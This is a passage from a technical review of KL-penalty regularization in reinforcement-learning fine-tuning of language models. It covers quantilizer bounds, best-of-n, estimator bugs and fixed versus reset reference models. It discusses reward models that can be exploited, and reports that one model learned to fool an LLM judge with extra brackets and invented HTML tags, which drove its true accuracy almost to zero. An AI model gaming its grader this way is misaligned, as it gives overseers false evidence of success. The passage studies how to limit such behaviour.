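| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 | 0.18 |

The first column applies to an exact tilt with β = 0.217, since its ratio limit is 100. At β = 0.165, the tilt could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 0.0004. The last column applies to a developer who controls only the divergence, for example by stopping training at 4.61 nats or adjusting β until the divergence reaches that value. If the reward were 1 for the harmful event and 0 for everything else, adjusting β to reach 4.61 nats would give β = 0.075, and the event would happen 38% of the time.

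### Best-of-n sampling

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with different rewards. For large n, the sampler almost always returns the better one, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit with n.

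The formula is accurate when each output is very unlikely, as with long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 271 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 0.00015 nats.

Setting the formula equal to 4.61 nats gives n ≈ 271. But best-of-271 has a looser limit on the density ratio than the quantilizer with the same divergence. This follows from the exact probabilities in the same paper. Let F be the chance that a base sample scores no higher than output y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs tie, best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. This equals F − F⁻, the base probability of y, times a sum of n terms that are each at most 1, so the density ratio is at most n.

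Best-of-271 can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 0.00027, compared with 0.0001 for the quantilizer and 0.38 under a bare KL limit. To match the quantilizer's ratio, a developer would set n = 1/q. Best-of-100, like a 0.01-quantilizer, can multiply the probability of any event by at most 100, and its divergence is only 3.62 nats.

If η = R/β and n = (exp(η) − 1)/η, Harrison and Manurangsi's expression for the tilt's exact worst-case drift becomes log n − (n − 1)/n, the same formula as for best-of-n. The tilt with β = 0.131 therefore has the same worst-case drift as best-of-271, although its ratio limit is nearly eight times as high.

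### What the guarantee costs in performance

Suppose the reward is a pass/fail test, and the base model passes 1% of the time. With β = 0.217, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by 100. Its success rate is

0.01 · 100 / (0.99 + 0.01 · 100) = 1/1.99,

or about 50%, with a drift of 1.63 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps exactly the passing answers, so it always succeeds, with a drift of 4.61 nats. Both have the same guarantee on hidden costs, but the tilt fails half the time.

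The tilt and the quantilizer each diverge from the base model only as much as their success rates require. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) proves this for the tilt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves it for the base model restricted to passing answers, which in this example is the quantilizer. The tilt approaches the quantilizer as β goes to zero.

The gap between the tilt and the quantilizer depends on how hard the task is. All three rules below have a density ratio limit of 100.

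| Base pass rate | Tilt, β = 0.217 | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 99.997% | 100% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.5% | 10% |

All three rules nearly always pass easy tasks. On very hard tasks, the ratio limit keeps the success rate low, so the choice of rule makes little difference. The tilt loses most when the base pass rate is close to q.

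Graded rewards can make the gap larger. Suppose no outputs tie and each output's reward is the share of the base model's outputs that it beats. The expected reward is then the probability that an output beats a fresh sample from the base model. This probability is 99.5% for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and 99% for best-of-100, but only 79% for the tilt with β = 0.217. The tilt's KL divergence from the base model is only 0.58 nats, and its largest density ratio is 4.7, far below the quantilizer's 100.

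The tilt falls so far short of its limit because exp(R/β) is a bound that must hold even for the worst possible distribution of rewards. The exact maximum ratio is exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs. A developer who can estimate Z from base samples could lower β until this ratio reaches 1/q. With the graded reward above, that happens at β = 0.01, and the tilt then wins 99% of comparisons, the same as best-of-100. But a β chosen this way is valid only for the prompts and reward the developer measured.

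Pass/fail tests show the danger. Dymetman recommends choosing a target success rate μ and deriving β from it. For a base pass rate of p, the success formula gives

β = 1 / log( μ(1 − p) / ((1 − μ)p) ).

With p = 0.01, a 90% success rate requires β = 0.147 and a 99% rate requires β = 0.109. The density ratio stays below 100 in both cases because a success rate can't exceed 1. But the same training run might include a prompt that the base model passes only once in 10,000 attempts. At β = 0.109, the tilted model passes it about half the time, and the passing answers become about 4,950 times as likely as before. If the test can be fooled, some of those answers may be ones the developer never wanted. Setting β = R/log(1/q) avoids this risk because it requires no assumptions about the prompts.

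### Reading a published β

Published penalty strengths range from 0 to 0.1. Comparing them with the values above first requires checking the scale of the reward, the unit of the KL term and the number of reference models.

The required penalty depends most on the scale of the rewards. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the best and worst rewards in a mixed group are at least 2 apart, and as much as 4.1 for a pass/fail test and groups of 16. Matching a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore requires a β of at least 0.434 instead of 0.217, and up to 0.90 if only one answer in the group passes or only one fails.

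The KL term usually needs no conversion, even where the code averages over tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method for learning from human preferences, in which the per-token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole output, so β means the same as in the formulas here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the loss. The version in *ShorterBetter* (2025) averages the reward term and the KL term together over the tokens of each output. This divides both by the output's length, so their relative weight doesn't change. *DeepTool* (2026) divides both terms by the total number of tokens in the group, with the same result.

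In *ShorterBetter*'s version, the match is only approximate when outputs differ in length, because each token of a short output gets more weight. The discrepancy would be much larger if the code averaged only the KL term over tokens. A nominal β of 0.05 would then act like 0.0001 on a 500-token output.

The limit also has to cover the same unit of behaviour as the quantilizer. The theorem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concerns a limit on an agent's behaviour over its whole lifetime. A limit of 4.61 nats on each output is far looser, because it allows up to 461 nats over a hundred outputs.

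### How published values compare

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for post-training, tried β values from 0.01 to 0.1 in its main runs with checkable rewards. The reward included a penalty of 10 for unfinished answers, so its range was at least 10, and matching q = 0.01 would have taken a β of at least 2.17, rather than the 0.217 needed for a range of 1. In the same paper, lowering β increased divergence from the initial model, but on two sets of mathematics problems more divergence did not necessarily improve the training reward.

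*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained with β = 0.001 on standardized rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. The developers replaced the reference model every 400 steps over 10,400 steps, so the run used 26 references. If each 400-step stage counts as one round with a reward range of 2, matching a quantilizer with q = 0.01 requires β = 26 · 2/4.61 ≈ 11.3.

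GRPO's original default was β = 0.04. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared it with 0.001 and found that the weaker penalty did slightly better on three of four measures, for example 56.3 against 53.9 on classification. At 0.04, training also became unstable for about 200 steps, during which the model wrote long, often nonsensical answers. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.0001 to train small models to answer questions about videos.

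| Training run | Published β | Lowest β that matches q = 0.01 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.17 | 22 to 217 times |
| GRPO's original default | 0.04 | 0.434 | 11 times |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.434 | 4,300 times |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | 11.3 | 11,000 times |

For learned reward models, the comparison depends on the range of the rewards, R, which papers often leave out. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* uses β = 0.05 with three such models, and Lambert gives the same value as the default in open-instruct, an open-source training library. Rearranging the formula gives R = β · log(1/q), so β = 0.05 matches a quantilizer with q = 0.01 only if the rewards span no more than 0.23.

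Many recent recipes use no penalty. *DeepTool* sets β to zero, and so does *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which cites earlier findings that a penalty can hurt when the reward is exact. *AGPO* (2026) tested β values of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems, and zero did slightly best, with 77.2% accuracy on the MATH test compared with 76.3% for β = 0.001. However, performance without the penalty declined noticeably when training ran for hundreds of steps.

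The R/β limit can't explain why tiny penalties sometimes help. Liao and colleagues found that training easily collapsed at β = 0, and that β = 0.0001 prevented it. With a reward range of 2, β = 0.0001 limits drift only to 20,000 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. A divergence of 1,000 nats is penalized by only 0.1 units of reward, so the penalty may mainly discourage extreme divergence. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without the early penalty, the model's entropy (a measure of how varied its outputs are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. The schedule slowed that fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer, but nothing in the objective limits drift once β reaches zero.

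None of these experiments tested a penalty strong enough to match a quantilizer, so they don't show how much one would reduce performance. The theory suggests that the loss could be modest on problems the base model sometimes solves. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. That change requires an average drift of at least 0.96 nats per problem, well below the 4.61 nats that a 0.01-quantilizer allows. If the base model had solved every problem 15.6% of the time, an exact tilt with a raw pass/fail reward would have reached 65% at β = 0.434 and 95% at β = 0.217. But competition problems vary widely in difficulty, and with a ratio limit of 100, a problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts can reach a success rate of at most 1%.

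## Does training with a fixed anchor reach the policy the theory describes?

Gradient training with a frozen anchor can converge to the exponential tilt, but it may need far more steps than a real run would take. The R/β limit covers the optimum of the penalized objective and any model that scores at least as well on that objective as the base model. It doesn't describe the path training takes, and during training a model can almost stop producing its best answers while its drift stays small. The training code may also apply a different penalty from the one in the formula, in which case the limit may not hold.

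### How training can lose the best answer

Huang and colleagues judge a model by how many samples it needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. Write Y* for the set of responses with the highest reward on prompt x. They define response coverage as

C_π = E_x[ 1/π(Y*|x) ].

Lower values of C_π are better. A model that gives an optimal response one time in six has C_π = 6, and best-of-40 sampling from it would almost always find one.

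Their Theorem 2.1 shows that training can ruin a good starting point. For any small target ε, meaning how close the model should come to the highest reward, they construct a problem with one prompt and these responses:

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The model is a list of scores, one per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, with exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. At first, each step changes a response's score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward.

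With ε = 0.001, the average reward starts at 0.499, so the best and second-best responses are both about 0.5 above it. Each step in a response's score is proportional to the response's probability. The second-best response is twice as common as the best, so its score rises twice as fast, while each bad response is so rare that its score barely falls. The second-best response therefore takes probability from the best response as well as from the bad ones. By the time the bad responses have lost most of their probability, the best response is rare too, so its score rises very slowly.

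Expected reward increases at every step of this phase, but the coverage cost grows from 6 to exp(Θ(1/√ε)), where Θ means "of the order of". This happens with or without a KL penalty toward the base model. With the proof's explicit constants, the coverage cost reaches at least 388 at ε = 0.001, and training needs at least 680 steps at the largest learning rate the theorem allows. At ε = 0.0001, the coverage cost exceeds ten billion and training needs at least 57 billion steps. At ε = 0.01, the lower bound on the coverage cost is below the starting value of 6, so the theorem doesn't establish that collapse occurs.

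Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in real training because their example is so simple. However, the lost reward in the example is tiny, since a model that always gives the second-best response at ε = 0.001 scores 0.997. A fixed pass/fail test on a single prompt can't cause the failure, because expected reward is then the probability of an optimal response, so the two rise and fall together. The failure requires at least three levels of reward, or several prompts that share the same weights.

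### Why the penalty acts too late

To stay within ε of the highest reward, the model must give the best response at least two thirds of the probability, since every other response loses at least 3ε. The odds of best to second best therefore have to rise from 1:2 to at least 2:1, a factor of four. A tilt changes those odds by exp(3ε/β), so

β ≤ 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε.

For ε = 0.001, β can be at most 0.0022. Suppose that, with β at 0.0022, the best response has become a thousand times rarer than under the base model. The penalty then adds only 0.0022 · log 1,000, or 0.015, to that response's effective reward, and the gradient multiplies this by the response's small probability. The penalty therefore has no substantial effect until the response has almost disappeared.

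Huang and colleagues also prove that in this example, training under any penalty weak enough to meet the target eventually converges to the tilt. The theory therefore describes the correct endpoint, but a real run may stop long before reaching it. Even a weak penalty may help, since their lower bound at ε = 0.001 is 680 steps with one and about 4 × 10²⁵ without.

The theorem doesn't cover penalties strong enough to match a typical quantilizer. With β = 0.217, the tilt in this example gives the best response 33% of the time, twice as often as the base model, and has an expected reward of 0.988. It never comes within 0.001 of the highest reward, so the theorem's condition is never met. The theorem does apply at the published penalty strengths of 0.001 and below.

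### Discarding an answer costs little divergence

Coverage collapse can happen without exceeding the limit on total drift. While the collapse lasts, the best response stays at most half as likely as the second best. The model's divergence from the base model then can't exceed log 3, or 1.10 nats, which it reaches if the second-best response takes all the probability. This is well below the R/β limit, which is at least 460 nats at ε = 0.001.

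The divergence stays small because KL(π‖π₀) averages over outputs that the new model writes, so an output that it never writes adds nothing. Suppose training removes a set of outputs with base probability δ and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Every remaining output becomes 1/(1 − δ) times as likely, and the divergence is

log( 1/(1 − δ) ).

If the original model adds a warning to one reply in six (δ = 1/6), training could remove every warning while diverging from that model by log(6/5), or 0.18 nats.

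The opposite divergence, KL(π₀‖π), averages over what the base model writes, so it grows as the warnings disappear. It is 3.4 nats if the probability of the warnings falls from 1/6 to 10⁻¹⁰, and infinite if that probability falls to zero.

A quantilizer's guarantee still holds after this kind of loss. Each reply without a warning is at most 1.2 times as likely as before, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm rises by at most 20%. In Huang and colleagues' example, no response becomes more than three times as likely during the collapse. The immediate damage is to performance, but a developer who sees the reward stall may weaken the penalty or start moving the anchor, and either change loosens the limit on drift.

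### Strong penalties with repeated resets

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong and reset the reference every round, so that each round's target is only a mild tilt of the latest model. If every round reached its target exactly, no optimal response would ever become less likely, and after T rounds the expected reward would be within β · log(C_base)/T of the maximum, where C_base is the base model's coverage cost.

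A simulation illustrates this with a second-best response whose reward is 0.8 and a best response whose base probability is 1/16. With a frozen anchor and β = 0.042, training took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. With β = 1.28, it took 2,911 steps when the anchor was reset every 100 steps and 520 when it was reset every 10.

In practice, each round of training only approximates its target, so the main theorem allows a small error. Each new model must be within 1/(64 · C_base · T² · log(eT)) nats of that round's exact tilt, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats for C_base = 6 and T = 100 rounds. If every round meets this tolerance, the theorem guarantees that on at least 79% of prompts, every model in the run gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did.

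Huang and colleagues' full guarantees, which also account for the number of samples and gradient steps, assume a simplified model that trains one layer of weights on top of frozen features, with a reward that is linear in the same features. The researchers treat each response as a single unit and don't cover tasks with several turns. They also point out that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, while the theory calls for solving each round's optimization problem accurately.

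Resets remove the R/β limit, but if every round is exact, total drift from repeated tilting is still at most log(1/π₀(Y*|x)) on each prompt and at most log C_base on average. So the small coverage coefficient C_base that makes the remedy efficient also keeps total drift small. In the simulation, the ceiling on drift is log 16, or 2.77 nats, compared with 2.51 for the frozen-anchor optimum. But Y* contains the highest-scoring responses, whether or not they are good. If the only one is a text that fools the grader and has a base probability of 10⁻¹², the ceiling is 27.6 nats.

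The two-penalty objective derived earlier might combine the advantages of both anchors. With exact rounds, a strong penalty toward the previous model keeps training on the path of tilts, and a penalty toward π₀ sets where the path ends. The theorem doesn't cover this combination. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* proves that its updates are equivalent to a form of PPO with both penalties, but its experiments use a setting that makes the penalty toward the previous model zero.

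### When the code applies a different penalty

Even with enough steps, training can only converge to the tilt if the code computes the right gradient. For a sampled output y, the correct gradient of the KL term is the average of

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) · ∇log π(y).

The traditional method handles the KL penalty correctly by subtracting β times the log ratio from the reward and treating the result as a constant when differentiating. Many newer programs instead add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiate it automatically. This can give the wrong gradient because KL(π‖π₀) depends on the model both through the log ratio and through which outputs the model samples, and differentiating the estimate accounts only for the log ratio.

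Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare three estimates, usually called k1, k2 and k3:

- k1 is the log ratio itself. As a loss, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise and no penalty, whatever the value of β.
- k2 is half the square of the log ratio. It is a biased estimate of the divergence, but as a loss it gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current model.
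- k3 is π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is the form that GRPO uses. As a loss, it replaces the log ratio in the gradient with 1 − π₀(y)/π(y).

| Density ratio of the sampled output | Correct weight in the gradient | Weight from k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.6 | −99 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.00 |

The weight from k3 levels off at 1, so it is nearly the same for an output that has become a hundred times more likely as for one that has become a million times more likely.

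*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that training with k3 as a loss actually penalizes the opposite divergence, KL(π₀‖π). The optimum is then no longer the exponential tilt but

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This breaks the limit on total drift. Suppose an output with base probability 10⁻⁶ has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and β = 0.217. Under the intended penalty, the optimal model produces the output 0.01% of the time. Under the reversed penalty, it does so 78% of the time, with a drift of 10.3 nats, more than twice the R/β limit of 4.6. For even rarer outputs, the probability stays near 1 − β while the log ratio keeps growing, so there is no limit on drift at any β below 1.

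In theory, the reversed penalty protects against coverage collapse. When an output becomes very rare, the average upward push on its score approaches β · π₀(y) instead of vanishing. But that push comes from samples of the output itself, which carry enormous weights. If the model now produces the output once in ten billion attempts, no realistic batch will contain it.

GRPO applies k3 to each token separately, so the formula is exact only for one-token answers. For longer outputs, the gradient doesn't correspond to any standard divergence between whole outputs. Anyone who compares GRPO's published β values with a quantilizer is therefore assuming a penalty that the usual code doesn't implement.

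Treating tokens separately is a problem even with the right estimator, because each token is penalized only for its own divergence, as explained earlier. Discounting can also weaken the penalty on late tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* notes that the per-token penalties add up to the whole-output divergence only when the discount factor is 1. At 0.99, the penalty on the 500th token would have less than 1% of its full weight.

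How much these errors matter depends on how far the model drifts. *On a few pitfalls* first reports experiments on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. Correct gradients brought the model close to the tilt, and closer with more samples per step, while using k1 or k3 as a loss did not bring it close. The paper then reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 gave similar reward at each level of divergence, probably because the model stayed near its starting point, where the two directions of KL are almost equal. Using k1 as a loss gave the least reward for a given divergence.

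In their third experiment, they started far from the reference, training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between them. With separate token losses, the correct estimator reduced the divergence steadily and k3 made little progress. The whole-output gradient reduced it faster than either. A long self-training run may also end up far from its reference, but they left that case for future work. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that early research on human feedback varied the strength of the penalty but did not systematically study how the choice of estimator affects the trained model.

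Samples from an earlier version of the model can also weaken the penalty. Suppose an output had a probability of 0.1% under both the base model and the version that generated the batch, and the current model has since raised it to 10%. That output should contribute 0.1 · log 100, or 0.46 nats, to the divergence, but an uncorrected average over the old batch gives it only 0.0046. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each output by how much likelier it is under the current model than under the version that generated it. PPO applies this weight automatically when the penalty is part of the reward, though it also clips large updates. Liu and colleagues report that programs with the penalty in the loss usually omit the correction.

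### How to measure total drift

The KL value on a training dashboard may differ from total drift because it may be averaged per token, come from an old batch, or be measured against a reference model that has since been replaced. In the last case, the value drops to zero each time the reference is reset. To measure total drift, a team has to keep the original model and compare each round's model with it directly.

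In each round, the team would sample fresh outputs from the latest model, π, on a fixed set of prompts. For each output, it would sum log π − log π₀ over all the tokens, where π₀ is the original model, without clipping or dividing by length, and then average the sums. Both log probabilities should come from the same software and use the same sampling settings. A model that generates its training data at temperature 0.7 has a different output distribution at temperature 1, and the two distributions can drift by different amounts.

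The team should save the log ratio for every prompt and every output, since the average can hide a large drift on one prompt. Sampling can also miss rare outputs. If the model writes a particular output once in a thousand times, a sample of a thousand will contain no copies of it 37% of the time. The largest log ratio in the sample is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the team can't use the log to confirm that a model meets a quantilizer's density limit.

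The choice of prompts matters because training can change behaviour on tasks it did not include. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) measure drift on a separate set of reference prompts where the model's behaviour should stay the same. They use KL(π₀‖π), which averages over outputs from the base model. A team can generate these outputs once and reuse them every round. Measuring KL(π₀‖π) would also reveal answers the model has stopped giving, whose loss barely raises KL(π‖π₀).

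Jung and colleagues also show how much a given amount of drift can change behaviour. If the average divergence is D nats, the probability of any chosen set of bad outputs rises by at most √(D/2), averaged over the prompts. That limit is 10 percentage points at D = 0.02. It reaches 100 points at D = 2, so it guarantees nothing at or above that divergence.

Counting how often a behaviour occurs can check the logged drift. If a phrase appears in 0.1% of the base model's outputs and 50% of the new model's on the same prompts, average drift must be at least 2.76 nats. A logged value of 0.5 nats would then be a measure of something other than total drift.

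The team should also record β, the reward range, the estimator, the age of the samples and the date of every reference reset. Without these records, the team can measure how far the model has moved but can't tell which limit, if any, applies to the next round.

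## What have experiments comparing fixed and updated reference models found?

Updating the reference model often raises scores on the training task, by as much as 16 percentage points in one set of experiments. In other experiments, a fixed reference did as well or better. Most of the researchers wanted to know which choice gives the better model, so they measured task scores more often than total drift. Several experiments also changed the effective strength of the penalty or the state of the optimizer along with the reference, which makes it hard to isolate the reference's effect.

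### Three rounds of preference training on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2024. They first fine-tuned Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Google model, to solve mathematics problems using Python code. They split 60,000 training problems into three sets, one per round. In each round they sampled 30 solutions per problem (20 from the latest model and 10 from the previous round's), checked the final answers, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. They trained on the pairs with a version of DPO adapted to solutions that alternate between reasoning and code output. One run kept the initial fine-tuned model as its reference, and another replaced the reference every round. Both used the same penalty strength.

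| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| After three rounds, fixed reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| After three rounds, updated reference | 83.9% | 51.2% |

The fixed-reference run gained a little over a third as much as the updated one. The gap between the runs is about 2.7 standard errors on the GSM8K test, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and about 3.2 on the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems. These standard errors account for the chance selection of test problems but not for variation between repeated training runs.

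The same coefficient limits total drift less when the reference is updated. By the β/T identity, three exact rounds with an updated reference have the same optimum as a fixed reference with a third of the penalty strength. For example, if the starting model solves a problem 30% of the time, three rounds with an updated reference, a pass/fail reward and β = 1 raise the success rate to 90%, with 0.78 nats of drift. A fixed reference with the same β reaches 54%, with 0.12 nats of drift, but it would also reach 90% with β = 1/3. A fixed-reference run with a weaker penalty might therefore have closed some or all of the gap in the table.

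The comparison also can't test the R/β limit. A program decided which solution in each pair was better, so the same one always won, and in that case DPO's penalty sets no finite limit on drift at any strength. Short training probably did more than the penalty to keep both models close to where they started. Xiong and colleagues trained for at most one epoch per round and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out problems, usually after 150 to 600 steps.

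They accept the extra movement in mathematics because the reward is accurate, though this puts other skills at some risk. Both of their test sets come from the same sources as the training problems, so the scores don't measure any loss in those other skills.

There is some evidence of such losses in image generation. Zhu and colleagues list results for Flow-GRPO, an earlier method for training image generators, with and without a KL penalty. Both versions scored 0.95 on the training task, which was to draw the right objects in the right arrangement. On a separate set of prompts, scores from a model of human preferences were 0.87 for the pretrained generator, 1.03 for the version trained with the penalty, and 0.44 for the version trained without it. The experiment didn't compare different reference models, but it shows that a high score on the training task can hide losses elsewhere.

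### Summaries and chat instructions

Ackermann and colleagues compared fixed and updated reference models on more models, and with rewards that a model can exploit. Their first task was TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts. In place of human judgement, they used a large "gold" reward model, both to label the preference data for training a smaller reward model and to judge the finished summaries against human-written ones. They trained the language models only on the smaller model's scores.

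| Share of summaries preferred to the human-written one | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets gave clearly better results than a fixed reference for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference.

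Resetting the reference did not consistently improve DPO. The version with resets scored between 1.4 points below and 1.8 points above ordinary DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help by keeping the model away from outputs that the reward model badly overrates, and DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Xiong and colleagues found a large benefit in a DPO loop, but they collected new preference pairs from the latest models in every round.

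The second task was AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences and judged the results. On this task, Ackermann and colleagues also tried training with no penalty, and with a penalty on the size of the gradient instead of the KL penalty.

| Share of responses preferred to the reference response | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
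|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The fixed reference scored 3.6 points higher than the updated one on the largest model, and the two were within about half a point of each other on the smaller ones. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment was repeated, with three separately trained starting models and reward models. In those repeats, the gradient penalty did much better than either KL method when the reward model was weak. Resets did slightly better than the gradient penalty with the most accurate reward model, so their benefit may depend on having a fairly good one.

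Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately for each model size. That is a fair way to find the best method, but the fixed and reset runs generally had different values of β as a result. The win rates therefore don't show what happens when a developer changes the reference and leaves β alone.

### Why a weaker fixed penalty did not match the resets

Resets appear to do more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared them with a fixed reference at a range of values of β, using TL;DR and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. When they plotted the gold model's score against divergence from the initial model, none of the fixed penalties matched the resets. A schedule that divides β by i in iteration i also did worse, even though it has the same exact optimum as the resets.

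A short calculation narrows down the possible reasons. Suppose the first i − 1 iterations end exactly at their tilts, so that log(π_{i−1}/π₀) equals (i − 1)·r/β plus a constant. Under the schedule, the net reward for an output in iteration i is

r − (β/i) · log(π/π₀) = (1/i) · [ r − β · log(π/π_{i−1}) ] + constant.

The bracketed term is the net reward under a reset. The constant has no effect on training, so both methods push every output in the same direction, but the schedule's push is 1/i as strong as the reset's. Ackermann and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels most of the 1/i factor. If each iteration had been exact, the two runs should have been nearly identical.

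The difference must therefore come mainly from iterations that don't end at the exact tilt, or from code that applies a different penalty. Suppose an iteration leaves an output with an extra log ratio e(y) beyond the tilt. The schedule subtracts β · e(y) inside the bracket, which pulls the model back. A reset makes e(y) part of the new reference, so the penalty no longer acts on it. Resets therefore preserve whatever training did beyond the tilt, useful or harmful. If the code used GRPO's usual k3 loss, the exact optima would differ too, because the β/T identity holds only for the intended penalty.

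Ackermann and colleagues argue that the resets preserved something useful. In a run with the Pythia model, the gradient was large at the start of each iteration, while the reward climbed quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, as did sharpness and the training reward model's error in predicting the gold model's preferences between the current model's outputs. They estimated sharpness by adding 32 random perturbations to the weights and recording the largest drop in reward. On their account, the model settles into a region where small changes to the weights lower the reward less and the reward model is more accurate, and the next iteration starts from there. They found it important to keep training after the reward had stopped rising, because the gradient shrinks only then.

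The supporting proof assumes continuous, normally distributed actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption holds for text. The AlpacaFarm results are better evidence. A direct penalty on the gradient did best at all three sizes without a KL penalty. But such a penalty doesn't measure distance from the base model, so it doesn't limit drift.

### Is the penalty just a form of early stopping?

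An older result suggests that a fixed penalty offers little that early stopping doesn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), also trained against one reward model and judged the results with a gold one. Runs with and without a KL penalty followed the same curve of gold score against divergence from the initial model. The penalty affected only how far along the curve a run went, so stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have given the same score. They were less confident in this finding than in their others because it was sensitive to the training settings.

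The AlpacaFarm results don't fit this explanation well. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, but the fixed penalty still beat no penalty by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points at the three sizes. The comparison is inexact because the runs didn't stop at equal divergence. The TL;DR plot gives more direct evidence. Resets did better there than every fixed penalty, which could not have happened if a single curve related divergence to true quality.

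How much the penalty helps also depends on how easily a model can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward: a program that checked the answer and its format, and a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5.

| Reward and model size | True accuracy, no penalty | True accuracy, fixed-reference penalty |
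|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training. Without a penalty, it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the program provided the reward, the penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by eight points. This supports Xiong and colleagues' reason for letting the model move further when the reward is accurate. It also makes success on mathematics poor evidence for loosening the penalty when a model judges the answers.

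### Resetting the reference when training stalls

In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues (2025) reset the reference for a different reason. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, using a KL penalty with β = 0.0001. They found that as training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the model's updates shrank. To fix this, they made a recent copy of the model the new reference and restarted the optimizer.

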